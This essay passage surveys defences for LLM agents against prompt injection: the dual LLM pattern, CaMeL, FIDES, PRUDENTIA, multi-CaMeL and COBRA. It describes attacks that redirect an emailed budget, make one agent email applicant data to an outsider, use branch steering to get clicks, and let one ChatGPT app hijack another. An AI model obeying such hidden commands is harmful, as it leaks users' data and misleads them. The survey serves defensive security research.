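Suppose a user tells an assistant to find Bob's address in the organiser's latest email and send him the budget. The email comes from outside and may contain a hidden command. In the dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans which tools to use, but never reads the email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. In one version, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the system opens the email:

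```
email   = read_latest_email(sender="organiser")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_file("budget.pdf", to=address)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. It fetches the email, passes it to the quarantined model and stores the reply as a variable called `address`. The privileged model can use this name in its plan but can't access its value. The software looks up the value when it sends the file.

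A command hidden in the email can therefore affect some things and not others:

| Aim of the hidden command | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete files or send a second email | Fails, because the program has no such step |
| Send a different file | Fails, because the program already names the file |
| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | Can succeed, and the attacker gets the budget |
| Make the quarantined model return nonsense | Can succeed, and the task fails |

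The choice of actions is encapsulated from the email by construction, however gullible the quarantined model is. The address is not.

### Labels and policies

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also restricts the values that a plan uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The interpreter, the software that runs the plan, attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that developers wrote in advance. The policy examines the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

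One policy accepts a recipient only if the address comes from a trusted source, such as the user. This would block the attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's real one, because both come from the email and have the same label. Another policy checks whether the file's label lists the recipient as a permitted reader. If the budget's label lists Bob but not the attacker, the file can go to Bob but not to the attacker. The attacker could still redirect it to another permitted reader, and the policy works only if the label is correct.

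These labels come from information-flow control, an established method in computer security. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how to apply it to agents. Data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from several pieces of data gets their combined label:

$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad \{A, B, C\} \sqcup \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}.$$

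The first equation means that a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. The second means that only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its input, so nobody has to work out which parts the model used.

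Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system whose planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program. The planner sees trusted results directly, while FIDES hides untrusted ones in variables. The planner may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES's policies block many later actions.

FIDES can also restrict what the planner learns. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails proposes a meeting. The planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no, so the emails influence the planner's decision by at most one bit. A policy could allow this small risk. However, a hidden command could alter the meeting's details, and the emails' possible influence grows with each question, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations.

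### Security and lost function

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with them. The last result is unsurprising, because they had applied the untrusted label to every field that the benchmark's attacks use. In practice, developers have to label data without knowing where attacks will appear.

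The policies also prevented agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table gives percentages from tests without attacks. Its second column shows how many tasks require the planner to see earlier results before choosing the next step.

| Type of task | Next step depends on results | Completed by ordinary agent | Completed by ordinary agent with policies | Completed by FIDES with policies |
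|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 42.9 | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES fell furthest behind the ordinary agent in banking and messaging, by about 46 points each. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. The loss in travel depended more on the model's ability to use variables. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

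CaMeL has a similar drawback. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. Twenty-two of the others failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and the policies blocked most of the rest.

Simple filters can compare well with CaMeL on fixed sets of attacks, but they offer no guarantee against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than such filters, because it writes longer programs. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues,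 2026) cites research that bypassed more than a dozen defences that lack guarantees.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to systems like FIDES, because many ordinary agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. So they counted only the tasks that agents completed without approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid steps they would block. It can also ask the user to vouch for an email once instead of approving ten actions based on it. This saves effort, but if the user overlooks a hidden command in the email, the system will treat that command as trusted.

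### Several agents, branching plans and hidden leaks

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched information about job applicants from a database, the second summarised it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The second put the summary inside the message that told the third what to do, and the third treated the whole message as its user's instruction. So a command hidden in the database reached the third agent's planner, which emailed the data to an outsider.

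Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt.

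On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planners may reduce the loss. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The quarantined model's description of the screen determines which branch runs, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it without adding actions to the plan. Foerster and colleagues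 call this branch steering.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that limits in advance what each branch of an agent's plan may do, including which websites it may contact. On the paper's benchmark, branch steering succeeded 89.5% of the time against an ordinary two-model agent and never against COBRA, which completed 97% as many harmless tasks as that agent. An attack counted as successful only if it broke one of the plan's limits, so the result does not cover harm within those limits. COBRA also can't check effects on the computer that involve no web request or tool call.

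CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the complete plan before any of it runs. This makes it possible to enforce rules about the order of steps, such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate computer} \Rightarrow \text{approval already given}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path through the plan". A CaMeL policy examines one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement that a later step must happen, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. Checking in advance also avoids running half of a plan that the policies will eventually block. However, the checker has to treat any value whose source it can't yet determine as untrusted, so it rejects some safe plans.

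Even a correct policy may miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. FIDES controls direct flows of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent uses may infer something about what it has read. Costa and colleagues considered full non-interference too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a version of non-interference for agents that covers such leaks. Its criticisms of CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, include a gap in how the interpreter tracks labels. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the interpreter may leave `urgent` labelled as trusted, although its value depends on the email.

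*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show what the labels add. In a two-model agent without labels, a hidden command can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote private notes in a message that the plan sends. With labels, the agent achieves what amounts to non-interference for that plan, but it does so by never sending the message at all, whatever the quarantined model writes.

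### When the mediator is a model

These designs work because the software that enforces the policies doesn't interpret the text it handles. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which apps from different companies run inside ChatGPT and share one conversation, and the model decides which app to use and what information to give it. Wang and colleagues showed that one app can add text to the conversation that later changes how the model uses another, so a user who wants a hotel in Tokyo may get results for Osaka. All six ChatGPT models they tested followed such text.

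They considered giving each app its own separate context and having the main model check whatever an app returns. They compare this with the kernel of an operating system, which controls communication between programs. A kernel can check who sent a message and whether the sender has permission without interpreting the content. But a model must read a message to judge whether it is safe, and the message then becomes part of the context that determines the model's judgement, so they describe the model as "being *programmed*" by the messages it checks.

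Wang and colleagues conclude that such a mediator can reduce the risk but can't provide the guarantee that a kernel does. Their argument is convincing when the mediator has to judge the meaning of free text. It applies less to software that passes text on without reading it, as in the email example, or accepts only fixed fields such as a hotel's name and price. But this software would lose much of the flexibility that lets a user combine apps in conversation.

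### What the guarantee leaves out

A policy can control where a summary goes, but it does not make the summary accurate. If the user asks for a summary of the organiser's email, hidden text in the email may cause the quarantined model to leave out an important point or return nothing. The agent could then mislead the user while following every policy.

Developers also have to write the policies and label the data in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how labels can accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them, so they no longer distinguish one piece from another. It also notes that strict policies can stop an agent from following outside instructions it needs, such as those in a program's documentation.

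CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA have a more basic limitation with jailbreaks, because they treat the user as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their scope. In the poison case, the persona, the story and the request would all reach the privileged model. The harm is in the text of the answer, and a simple program can't recognise a poison recipe the way it can compare an address with a list, so the developer would still need refusal or a guard model. Code can help when the harm requires an action. For example, a purchasing program can reject every order for a certain chemical, whatever the user tells the model.

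One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns limits the influence of the user's own words. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply from the results. The customer can still influence the search, but their attempt at persuasion no longer reaches the model when it writes the quote. This works for narrow services, but a general assistant usually needs the user's message to write a useful answer.

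### Fodor's picture with a sealed planner

In Fodor's picture, sealed input systems pass their output to an open central system. The quarantined model resembles an input system because it receives only the email and a question, so the user's other files and earlier messages can't affect how it reads the email. The email itself can still mislead it, as the Müller-Lyer lines mislead vision.

The privileged model, CaMeL's planner, differs from Fodor's central system because it never sees what the quarantined model found. Limited central accessibility hides a perceptual module's intermediate steps from the central system, but the central system still receives the module's output, which can change any belief or plan. CaMeL thus encapsulates planning from what the system reads, although Fodor thought that deciding what to do could not be encapsulated.

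His argument helps to explain the loss of function, because anything in an email may affect what the agent should do next. Suppose the organiser's email also mentions that Bob left the project yesterday. A human assistant would probably check with the user before sending Bob the budget. CaMeL's program would send it anyway, unless the plan covered this case or a policy blocked the call. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks came from settling the plan before seeing the data, for example when a result showed that the task needed another step.

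FIDES is closer to Fodor's picture because its planner can open the email and consider everything in it. But if the planner opens the email, the policies will stop it from sending the budget unless the budget's label lists Bob as a permitted reader or the user approves.
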